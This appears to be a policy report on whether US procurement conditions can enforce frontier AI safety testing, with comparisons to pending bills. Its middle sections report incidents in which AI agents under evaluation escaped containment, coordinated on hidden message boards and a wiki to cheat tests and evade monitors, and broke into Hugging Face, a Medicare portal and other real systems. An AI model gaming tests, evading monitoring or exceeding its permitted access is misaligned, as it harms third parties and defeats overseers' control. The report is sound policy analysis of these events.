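| OpenAI (US) | Direct seller | Bound | Covered |
| Google (US) | Direct seller and cloud platform | Bound | Covered |
| xAI (US) | Direct seller | Bound | Covered |
| Microsoft (US) | Direct seller; also sells other developers' models | Bound if it meets ARI's spending or revenue test | Depends on its own training runs |
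| Anthropic (US) | Direct contracts in dispute since its exclusion; also through Palantir and cloud platforms | Bound only for direct contracts | Covered |
| Meta (US) | Mainly open weights that others can run | Bound only if it wants its own contracts | Probably covered |
| Nvidia (US) | Open weights; its main business is chips | Bound only if it meets ARI's test and wants its own contracts | Depends on its largest training run |
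| Safe Superintelligence (US) | None | Not bound | Lowest tier only, if it passes the threshold |
| Mistral AI (France) | Open weights and cloud platforms | Bound only if it meets ARI's test and wants its own contracts | Only if it passes the threshold |
| DeepSeek (China) | Open weights, no known federal sales | Not bound | On paper, if it passes the threshold; hard to enforce |

The entries in the last column are estimates because few companies have said publicly that they have passed 10^26 operations, according to a JD Supra article on California's frontier AI law. The article cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, warns that regulators using a computing threshold must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising it. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review its thresholds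 at least every two years, but they could only raise them.

Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that has not made outside sales a priority, is a difficult case for both approaches. ARI's spending test might well cover it, but the penalty is losing contracts, and it has none. The FRONTIER Act could reach it without a sale, but the duties to publish a safety framework and commission a yearly audit start at the bill's second tier, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could restrict its internal use of a model in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California's law has a similar gap because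 its heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Legislators could close these gaps by dropping the revenue tests, but purchasing officials have no equivalent fix.

### The objection about willing sellers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that purchasing policies, "no matter how strong, are not likely to fully address risks from frontier AI", because some developers don't sell to agencies. Pressure from others, such as insurers, investors and business customers, may not fill the gap, and some developers may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners.

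The paper nevertheless recommends purchasing conditions. It suggests that agencies require outside audits before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence, as a possible middle course between an industry-wide mandate and doing nothing. It predicts that this would make the government's own use of AI safer, help the auditing market grow and produce lessons for other settings. Its disagreement with ARI is therefore about how much the policy would achieve.

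A condition that binds the developers at the top of the table would cover much of the most capable AI, but not necessarily most of the danger, because risk is not proportional to market share. A single release can be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Brundage and colleagues add that an incident at one careless company can damage confidence in the whole industry.

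### Whether the willing firms need the rule least

Another worry is a selection effect, in which the developers most willing to accept testing are those that would behave well without it. Suppose, for illustration, that six developers each have a 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, and testing cuts that to 1 percent for the four that sell to the government. The chance of at least one dangerous release falls from about 26 percent to 13 percent. If the two that don't sell to the government are more careless and have a 15 percent chance each, testing the other four lowers the chance only from about 41 percent to 31 percent.

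The available evidence doesn't support the strong version of this claim. The developers with CAISI testing agreements, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, have at least shown that they are willing to be tested. But Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got from test environments into outside systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Two of the three companies with known incidents were already cooperating with CAISI, and they plainly needed outside checks.

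These incidents can't show which developers are safest, though. Companies choose what to disclose, so a careless developer that reports nothing looks better than a careful one that reports everything. Three companies are also too few for a meaningful comparison.

A developer that agrees to testing may also not accept the government blocking its models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the companies' positions in August. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and supported giving the government power to block high-risk models. Google preferred voluntary audits checked by an independent body under federal supervision. OpenAI wanted Congress to set a single national standard in place of state rules. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on models themselves, although Microsoft had a CAISI agreement.

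A purchasing condition reaches companies based on their willingness to sell on the government's terms, not their caution, and those terms cover much more than safety testing. Anthropic, for example, went further than any other developer in supporting compulsory testing, but the Pentagon excluded it after a dispute over military use.

The selection claim holds in a weaker form. A purchasing condition would least affect open-weight publishers, laboratories without products and foreign developers, and none of them obviously needs testing less than OpenAI or Google. For the companies that already work with CAISI, the condition would add the power to refuse a release, which is a real gain.

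### Complying across the company or building a separate version

A developer that wants federal business could put every new model through the evaluation, much as software companies, on Tillipman's account, made one accessible product for all buyers under Section 508. There is no clear case yet of a frontier developer doing this for safety because of a federal contract. The closest case was in late June 2026, when OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving access one by one, according to 高. The request affected OpenAI's commercial launch, so it had the company-wide reach that ARI wants, but it was not a contract term. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. If she is right, the episode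 is weak evidence of what a purchasing condition could achieve by itself.

The second response is to sell the government its own version. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, which agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud environments. Anthropic released Claude Gov in June 2025, a set of models for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. Cloud companies have also long run separate regions for government data. These cases weaken the comparison with Section 508, because AI companies seem willing to maintain a separate federal product when the government's needs differ enough.

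If a condition applied only to the model on sale, a developer could submit a separate government version for testing, pass, and release an untested model to everyone else. The example condition would prevent this because the developer's other new models must pass too. The developer might still argue that an update to an old model isn't a new one. The FRONTIER Act deals with a similar problem by counting later fine-tuning towards the computing threshold and by requiring a fresh report after a "substantial modification", which can include adding a feature or releasing the weights. ARI's proposal would need a similar definition.

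### Bargaining the condition down

Tillipman's account of the June executive order shows how quickly developers and their allies can change a proposal. Officials cancelled an Oval Office signing ceremony hours beforehand, after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, the president signed a revised order that cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30 and kept the disclaimer of licensing powers. Critics had argued publicly that the draft would slow American companies in competition with China, and some feared that voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement.

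The administration had also considered something close to the example condition. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, some officials wanted to require developers to submit models for review before release as a condition of holding government contracts. By the time of the report, the draft order included only voluntary vetting, although a poll had found that 82 percent of voters supported compulsory early access for the government. Industry pressure is a plausible cause of the change, but the report does not give a reason for it.

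The bargaining over GSA's clause is better documented because companies filed public comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir questioned whether GSA had authority to make a government-wide rule and called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. Nvidia made almost the reverse complaint on behalf of model makers, and the final clause addressed much of Nvidia's complaint by tying subcontractors' duties to government data.

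Companies also won softer terms on the model's behaviour. The June draft would have required contractors to ensure that a model was truthful and neutral. According to Mondaq, GSA replaced those duties with one to use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. A similar change to a safety condition could mean that contractors only had to try to pass a test.

Tillipman expects this kind of resistance to work less well against purchasing terms than against visible regulation, because opponents would have to fight thousands of separate solicitations and clauses. The GSA episode is evidence against this, at least where an agency writes one standard clause and asks for comments. She may still be right about a single agency that puts a testing preference into its own solicitation, where a developer has less warning and fewer allies. That condition would be harder to weaken but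 would cover only that agency's purchases.

### Leaving federal work

Tillipman observes that contractors "rarely walk away from the customer". Defence suppliers, for example, fought the CMMC rules for years but mostly stayed. Large technology companies have sometimes walked away. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees signed a protest letter. That October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications.

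Neither exit lasted. In December 2022 Google was one of four companies to win places on JEDI's successor, worth up to $9 billion, and in 2025 it accepted one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI agreements. Maven continued with other suppliers. Anthropic's case is different because the government excluded the company after it refused terms on military use.

These cases qualify Tillipman's observation but don't overturn it. They show that a large company can give up federal work when it has other customers and its staff object strongly. But none of them involved a developer leaving to escape a safety test, and employees who protested against work on drone footage might well welcome such a test. Federal sales are also a tiny share of the largest developers' revenue, so these companies could afford to stop selling to the government temporarily if a test threatened an important release. The 2018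 cases suggest that a developer that left would return when the terms or its priorities changed.

A developer may not need to leave the federal market completely. According to Will, some companies told GSA that its terms might push them to seek government work through other agencies. A developer could also stop signing federal contracts and let Palantir or a cloud platform sell its model instead. It would keep much of the revenue, and without a flow-down clause the example condition would no longer apply. This is probably the cheapest way to avoid the condition and the one its drafters should worry about most.

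### Ways to narrow the gap and what they cost

If the duty applied to the whole company, as ARI proposes, a developer could not avoid it by making a separate government version. This approach is legally riskier, since courts have been more sceptical of conditions that extend beyond the goods being bought. It also makes staying in the federal market less attractive, because a failed test can delay the developer's most profitable product.

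A flow-down clause that binds the model maker would cover sales through intermediaries. Palantir could deliver Claude to an agency only if Anthropic's new models had met the condition. Amazon and Google would have to ask for proof of this before offering Claude to federal customers on their platforms. The main contractor would carry much of the burden, because it would need information that only its supplier has. It might respond by dropping smaller developers, which would leave agencies with fewer models and make them more dependent on each one.

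Flow-down works badly for open-weight models because an integrator can download one without a contract with the publisher, so the publisher has not agreed to the terms. Nvidia warned GSA that publishers could not meet the flow-down terms in the June draft, which would have shut their models out of government contracts. In July, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open-weight models, partly because they help customers avoid dependence on one supplier.

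The government could avoid needing a publisher's signature by applying the requirement to the model itself. It could allow contractors to deliver only models on a list kept by CAISI, which could download and test an open-weight model without the publisher's help. That would protect agencies and might influence other buyers, but the test would come after the weights were public, too late to prevent misuse by anyone else. This approach would also require a change of policy, since White House officials said in August that their voluntary reviews would cover only closed models for now.

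## Frontier AI risks that arise outside any government sale

Several frontier risks, including open-weight release, can arise without any sale to the government, and some arise before the developer has a product to sell. The table sorts the main risks by where they arise and shows whether a product clause, a firm-level condition such as the example condition, or a general law could cover them.

| Where the risk arises | Product clause | Firm-level condition | General law |
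|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | No, because there is no product yet | Yes, if it covers conduct before release, which the example condition does not | Yes, unless it exempts testing |
| Internal deployment | No, because the developer delivers nothing | Only if it covers internal use | Yes, if it covers internal use |
| Theft of weights | Only for copies on servers that agencies use | Yes, for every copy a federal seller holds | Yes, for every developer, though thieves abroad are hard to reach |
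| Private or criminal users | Only indirectly, if everyone gets the same model | Yes, through the check before release | Yes, and it can also bind the users |
| Open-weight release | No, because the weights are usually public before an agency buys | Only for publishers that want contracts, and only before release | Yes for American publishers, hard to enforce abroad |
| The government's own use | Yes | Adds little | Seldom needed, since the agency can set its own terms |

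There is no reliable count of how often harm begins in each of these places. The best-documented incidents of 2026 come from training and testing, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records for that kind of failure after July. Developers know much less about what thieves and criminals do with models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they escaped their isolated test environments, cooperated through an unauthorised message board, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved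 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. It quarantined the main model's weights, delayed its frontier training runs and began to require monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools.

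The example condition would bind OpenAI, but its duty to pass an evaluation before release would never have applied to the internal research model that carried out most of the break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release that model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. OpenAI had started releasing its GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners in late June, but the government's involvement did not extend to how the company ran its own tests.

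OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards in customers' versions because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In a test it built after the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If that is right, an evaluation of the version on sale might reveal little about how the same model behaves in the laboratory.

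Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. An internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, while the models were still in training. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public account of what went wrong in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

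### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, and they treated real targets as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

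Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified the organisations four days later. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed the break-ins.

Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, kept attacking after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, while the newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but acknowledges that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

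The example condition would have had little influence on Anthropic in those months, because President Trump had already told agencies to stop using its products. Even if Anthropic had been an ordinary federal supplier, its internal research model would not have been evaluated. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 would have had to pass an evaluation before release, but officials would not have learned from a pass how Anthropic and Irregular had connected their test machines.

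Under the example condition, CAISI or outside assessors would run more tests of the kind that led to these breaches, probably with some safeguards switched off to measure a model's full abilities. Each test would need the containment that Anthropic's evaluation lacked. Without a security standard for evaluators, the condition could increase risk during testing while reducing it after release.

### The Medicare portal

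On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model under evaluation opened non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers and reached no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company learnt of the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents got into data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

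Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and agreed that the agency responsible for the portal might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He also said that OpenAI had reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. OpenAI improved its reporting after public embarrassment, rather than in response to a contract term.

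The example condition would have required an evaluation only if and when OpenAI released the model. An American contract would have given Australia no right to a warning. Existing hacking laws don't depend on a sale, and Australian officials are considering whether the breach violated them. However, such laws may be hard to apply when no person intended the intrusion. The government is also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would support.

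The breach helps the legal case for a firm-level condition in the United States because it was a failure during testing that reached a government's own systems. A president defending such a condition under the Procurement Act could argue that another failure like it might impose repair costs on a federal agency. That would link the condition to government spending more directly than a general fear of accidents does.

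### The September training run

OpenAI tightened its controls after July, but on 20 September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post for a search exercise. The company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), describes no damage to anyone outside the company.

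The failure to stop the run promptly is more worrying than the questions. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert belonged in that class, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

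OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes it as an internal research model, so a check before release would not have covered it.

### When the check would have come

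Each of these incidents happened before the example condition would normally apply, or involved a model to which it would never have applied.

| Incident | Began | Developer recognised the problem | Outsiders learned of it | Check under the example condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First unauthorised internet access, 26 May | 19–20 July, despite signs in late May | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | None for the main model, which was never meant for release |
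| Anthropic's tests | April | 23–24 July | 27 July | Before release of two models; none for the internal one |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Before release, if OpenAI released the model |
| September training run | 20 September | During the run | By 27 September | None, since OpenAI abandoned the model |

Testing earlier wouldn't solve this on its own, because there is no model to test before training, and early in training a model may not yet have the abilities that make it dangerous. Officials could instead check the developer's precautions, such as whether its test machines can reach the internet and whether anyone can stop a run at night. That would mean inspecting the company, as CMMC assessors do.

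A release check can still have some effect on earlier stages of development. If CAISI could ask how a model had behaved in training, and could fail it because of the answer, a developer would have a reason to keep good records and deal with problems as they arose. This incentive would be strong for a model the developer hoped to sell, but absent for one it meant to keep for research.

### Internal use and stolen weights

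Some developers use models internally well before they sell them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that OpenAI made available to a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. If a developer's own tests missed these failures, a government evaluation lasting a few weeks might miss them too. Officials could reduce that problem by asking for the record of internal use before deciding whether a model passes.

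Developers also use models to build other models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's agents took on more of its research work between January and August 2026, including running experiments, though they seldom did high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, but OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). If such a system introduced a hidden flaw into its successors, the flaw could spread through several research models before one of them was considered for release.

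A firm-level condition could cover internal use if its drafters said so, but the president would have to explain how a company's private research affects the cost of federal purchases. A general law such as the FRONTIER Act avoids that difficulty, and some state laws impose duties on internal use.

A capable model's weights are also worth stealing as soon as it is trained, which may be months before a release check. A firm-level condition could require developers to protect every copy, not just those on servers that agencies use. The July incident suggests that research systems need this protection. AI agents had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster before security staff shut them out, and a human intruder with that access might have looked for the weights. OpenAI has since added controls on access to weights.

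Preventing model theft is one of the better uses for a firm-level condition. The government has a direct interest as a customer, because a stolen model could help foreign spies attack federal networks. But no rule on developers can undo a theft.

### Risks after release

The example condition works best against misuse by private customers and criminals. A criminal cannot use a commercial chatbot to plan a cyberattack until the developer releases the model, so a check before release comes in time. Officials could test how much help the model gives and refuse a pass until the developer improved its safeguards.

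The developers' evidence suggests that safeguards matter at this stage. Anthropic says the protections on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did in the tests. OpenAI's finding about the production version of ChatGPT supports the same conclusion. Neither company's published account includes an outside check of these claims. A government evaluation could provide one, but it would have to test the safeguards as well as the bare model, and test them again when the developer changed them.

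OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the capabilities behind the Hugging Face break-in. Users can remove the safeguards from their own copies of an open-weight model, so the check before release is also the last opportunity to prevent misuse. Under the example condition, officials would have that opportunity only with publishers that wanted their own federal contracts, and they would struggle to stop a foreign laboratory even under a general law.

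Purchasing conditions can address risks from the government's own use of AI. An agency worried that an AI agent might delete or leak files can set terms like those in GSA's clause. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, alerted government bodies and businesses to the emerging risks of AI agents (Australian Signals Directorate (2026)). A careful buyer can act on such advice without a new law, but its contract can't protect another agency that bought a different product on weaker terms.

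### A condition that covers every stage

Supporters of purchasing conditions can answer that the conditions could apply before a model is released. The government could refuse to buy from a large frontier developer unless the developer isolated its tests, monitored its training runs and reported any escape within 72 hours, whatever it planned to do with the model. ARI already wants developers to report incidents involving unreleased models, though not only as a condition of sale.

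Under such a rule, OpenAI would have owed its first report in late May, more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials could have asked about the message board while it was still a minor internal problem. But a reporting duty works only if staff recognise what they are seeing. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. If the reporting period began only at "actual knowledge", as it does under GSA's clause, OpenAI might not have had to report until much later.

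Developers may also keep quiet about incidents they know of. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors, making more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September, a day after outside researchers published their findings, that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. A contractual duty to report would give a developer a stronger reason to disclose incidents, because concealing them could lose it federal business and expose it to a claim for false statements. Officials would still need auditors or access to logs to discover what a company had left out.

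A purchasing condition can impose a duty that the agency cannot fully enforce. If a developer refused to stop a dangerous training run, the agency could suspend its contracts, but the run could continue.

### The testing exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act

A statute can leave a similar gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown and fine a developer up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. Five days at the maximum penalty would cost a developer $100 million, as much as a year of its Pentagon agreement could pay at the agreement's ceiling.

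Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill covers companies that offer a system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

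The drafters probably didn't have this case in mind. A copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, and already contains the exclusion.

The department could try to interpret the bill in a way that avoids both limits. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials might argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that its evaluation qualified. Officials might also argue that a company which qualifies because of one commercial model owes the same duties for its unreleased models, since the bill refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity". They would have to win both arguments to cover the Hugging Face or Medicare portal incidents. The second might be enough for the September incident, which happened in training.

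Regulators could fix part of this themselves. The bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and the department could use that power to include unreleased models. The bill gives it no similar power over the definition of an incident, so removing the testing exclusion would probably take another act of Congress.

The exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding what they are doing, and a developer that ran 141,006 tests could not usefully report every simulated failure. Congress could keep the exclusion for those tests and withdraw it when a model affects a real system outside the test environment. That change would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face, at Anthropic's three victims and at the Medicare portal, provided the bill also covered unreleased models.

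Even then, the reports would go to the department, not to the organisation whose systems the model had entered. The 15-day limit might also have made little difference in the Medicare case, because OpenAI's email of 10 September would have met it if the company learnt of the breach after 26 August.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it lapses, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then rewrite the exclusion.

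## Safety conditions turned to other political ends

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a shutdown order only after an incident that meets the bill's definition. A president who works through contracts has more freedom in what he demands, and critics of purchasing conditions object to that freedom. An administration that can refuse to buy from developers whose models have not passed a safety test can also refuse those whose models give answers it dislikes. It could use the same kinds of orders, memoranda, clauses and penalties, with little public process.

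An administration might impose a separate political condition and leave the safety test unchanged, or it might add political content to the test, so that a model could fail because of the opinions in its output. The Trump administration has already imposed a political condition on AI purchases.

### From "woke AI" to a contract term

The first step was Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July 2025. In it he complained that developers had built ideological biases into their models. He cited an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, and a model that objected to misgendering someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

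The order told agency heads to "procure only those LLMs developed in accordance with" two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a language model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids it to slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. If a seller broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the seller for shutting the system down.

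Trump's stated reason for using contracts was that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but must not buy inaccurate models. Yet at the signing he urged all American companies to follow, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). He wanted the rule to spread to private products, just as supporters of safety conditions want theirs to.

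OMB's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), was due within 120 days and came out three weeks late, on 11 December. It told agencies to label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment". That wording helps an agency end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation, and it can expose the seller to liability under the False Claims Act. Sellers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. For some uses, an agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics.

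Vought, who heads OMB, left DEI out of his definition of neutrality. His memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The rule can still do harm, because officials who seldom check a vague requirement can choose which sellers to pursue.

On 8 May 2026 the Energy Department turned the memorandum into a contract clause, effective immediately. Under the department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), compliance is among the "material requirements of performance", and the department need not pay for work that doesn't meet them. A model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". If a seller doesn't correct a violation after written notice, the department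 can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system and record the failure in the seller's performance history. The clause does not yet apply to companies' contracts to run the department's laboratories.

The same clause lets the department ask what adversarial testing a developer did before deployment, and requires advance notice of changes to safety policies that could affect the government's results. Officials have put safety disclosures and a political condition in one clause, with one set of penalties. None of the three documents, from the president's order to the department's letter, mentions a period for public comment.

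### What public comment changed at GSA

GSA was writing its own clause during the same months, and it did ask for comments. Its March draft again named DEI as a dogma. The draft would also have required contractors to make commercial efforts to follow, on request, any OMB directive on AI issued during the contract, so developers would have agreed to try to meet conditions that had not yet been written.

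| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the model's answers | "Commercial efforts" to make it truthful and neutral | Ensure that it is truthful and neutral | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government's right to test | At any time, with no duty to reveal the method | At any time; method revealed only if the government cites bias against the seller | Kept, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
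| Seller's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Up to a cap set by the contracting officer | Up to 25 percent of the order |

The June draft set stricter rules for the model's behaviour than the March draft but had a fairer procedure. It added written notice and time to correct a fault before GSA could end a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* warned of practical consequences for contractors whose suppliers build safety policies into their models. For example, an agency might treat a model's refusal to discuss a subject as bias.

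The March draft had conflicted more directly with safety. It said that an AI system must not refuse a government request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or its supplier. *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026), a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a company would have to disable its safety guardrails whenever they blocked such a request. Tillipman argued more narrowly that a ban on refusals could make a model's answers less truthful, because developers often make models decline medical or legal questions that they might answer confidently but wrongly. The draft did not require companies to retrain their models, but GSA was using its buying power to remove safeguards. A later administration could use the same power to remove a safety test that it found inconvenient.

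In September, GSA removed most of the language that critics had called political. Tillipman, who in March had called it a "politically freighted performance requirement", responded "Hallelujah" and told FedScoop that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) expected the shorter version to do much less harm. He still thought an administration with a political agenda could interpret "reasonable efforts" broadly, and that an official could use the duty to try to pressure a seller.

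Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, worried more about the remaining right to test. She supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears it could let officials label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the company. FedScoop reported that the same right covers safety tests, so an agency could use it to check whether a model helps people make weapons or whether it criticises the president, and a seller could not tell from the clause which test to expect.

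The three critics also disagreed about the process. Tillipman did not object to GSA using a class deviation, arguing that agencies had gone too long without protection and that GSA had given industry an adequate hearing. McSherry thought GSA should have finished formal rulemaking first.

### Conditions on the company's conduct

The "unbiased AI" rules concern the model an agency buys, whereas NSPM-11, a national security memorandum of June 2026, concerns the conduct of the company. According to Tillipman, Trump used the memorandum to direct defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. The instruction also covers contracts on which such a firm is only a subcontractor.

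This has nearly the same form as the example condition with a flow-down clause. It covers the whole company's conduct and also applies to its work under other companies' contracts. An administration could use the same method for safety, or for another purpose, mainly by changing the list of policies. NSPM-11 also covers agencies whose national security systems Vought's memorandum had exempted. The words "where lawful" limit it, but a company that fears losing its defence work may change its conduct before any court decides what they mean.

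A government can completely reverse a purchasing condition, as the rules on contractors' diversity programmes show. President Trump replaced President Johnson's affirmative-action duty with a certification that contractors run no unlawful diversity programmes. His Executive Order 14398, signed on 26 March 2026, targeted contractors with racially discriminatory diversity programmes. GSA implemented the order by changing its class deviations, including the one on contractor responsibility.

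The newer diversity rules formally ban only discrimination, but a company has to guess which of its programmes an official would count as discriminatory, and it could lose contracts if it guesses wrong. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if officials could decide after the fact what made a model unsafe. The diversity rules have also led to lawsuits.

### What a safety condition would add

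Defenders of purchasing conditions can reply that governments have long used contracts for social aims. Even EFF, which told GSA to start over on the March draft, calls the practice "time-honored and often appropriate". A single contract at the Energy Department's Brookhaven National Laboratory has clauses on veterans, workers with disabilities, human trafficking, employees' right to work in the United States and products made from biological materials. Presidents of both parties have added such aims, as Clinton and Bush did with energy-saving equipment.

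This reply shows that political aims in contracts are normal, but some are easier to misuse than others. Congress wrote contractors' duties toward veterans and disabled workers into statutes, so a president cannot redirect them by signing an order. The "unbiased AI" rules have no such statute behind them, and neither would a safety condition that a president imposed alone.

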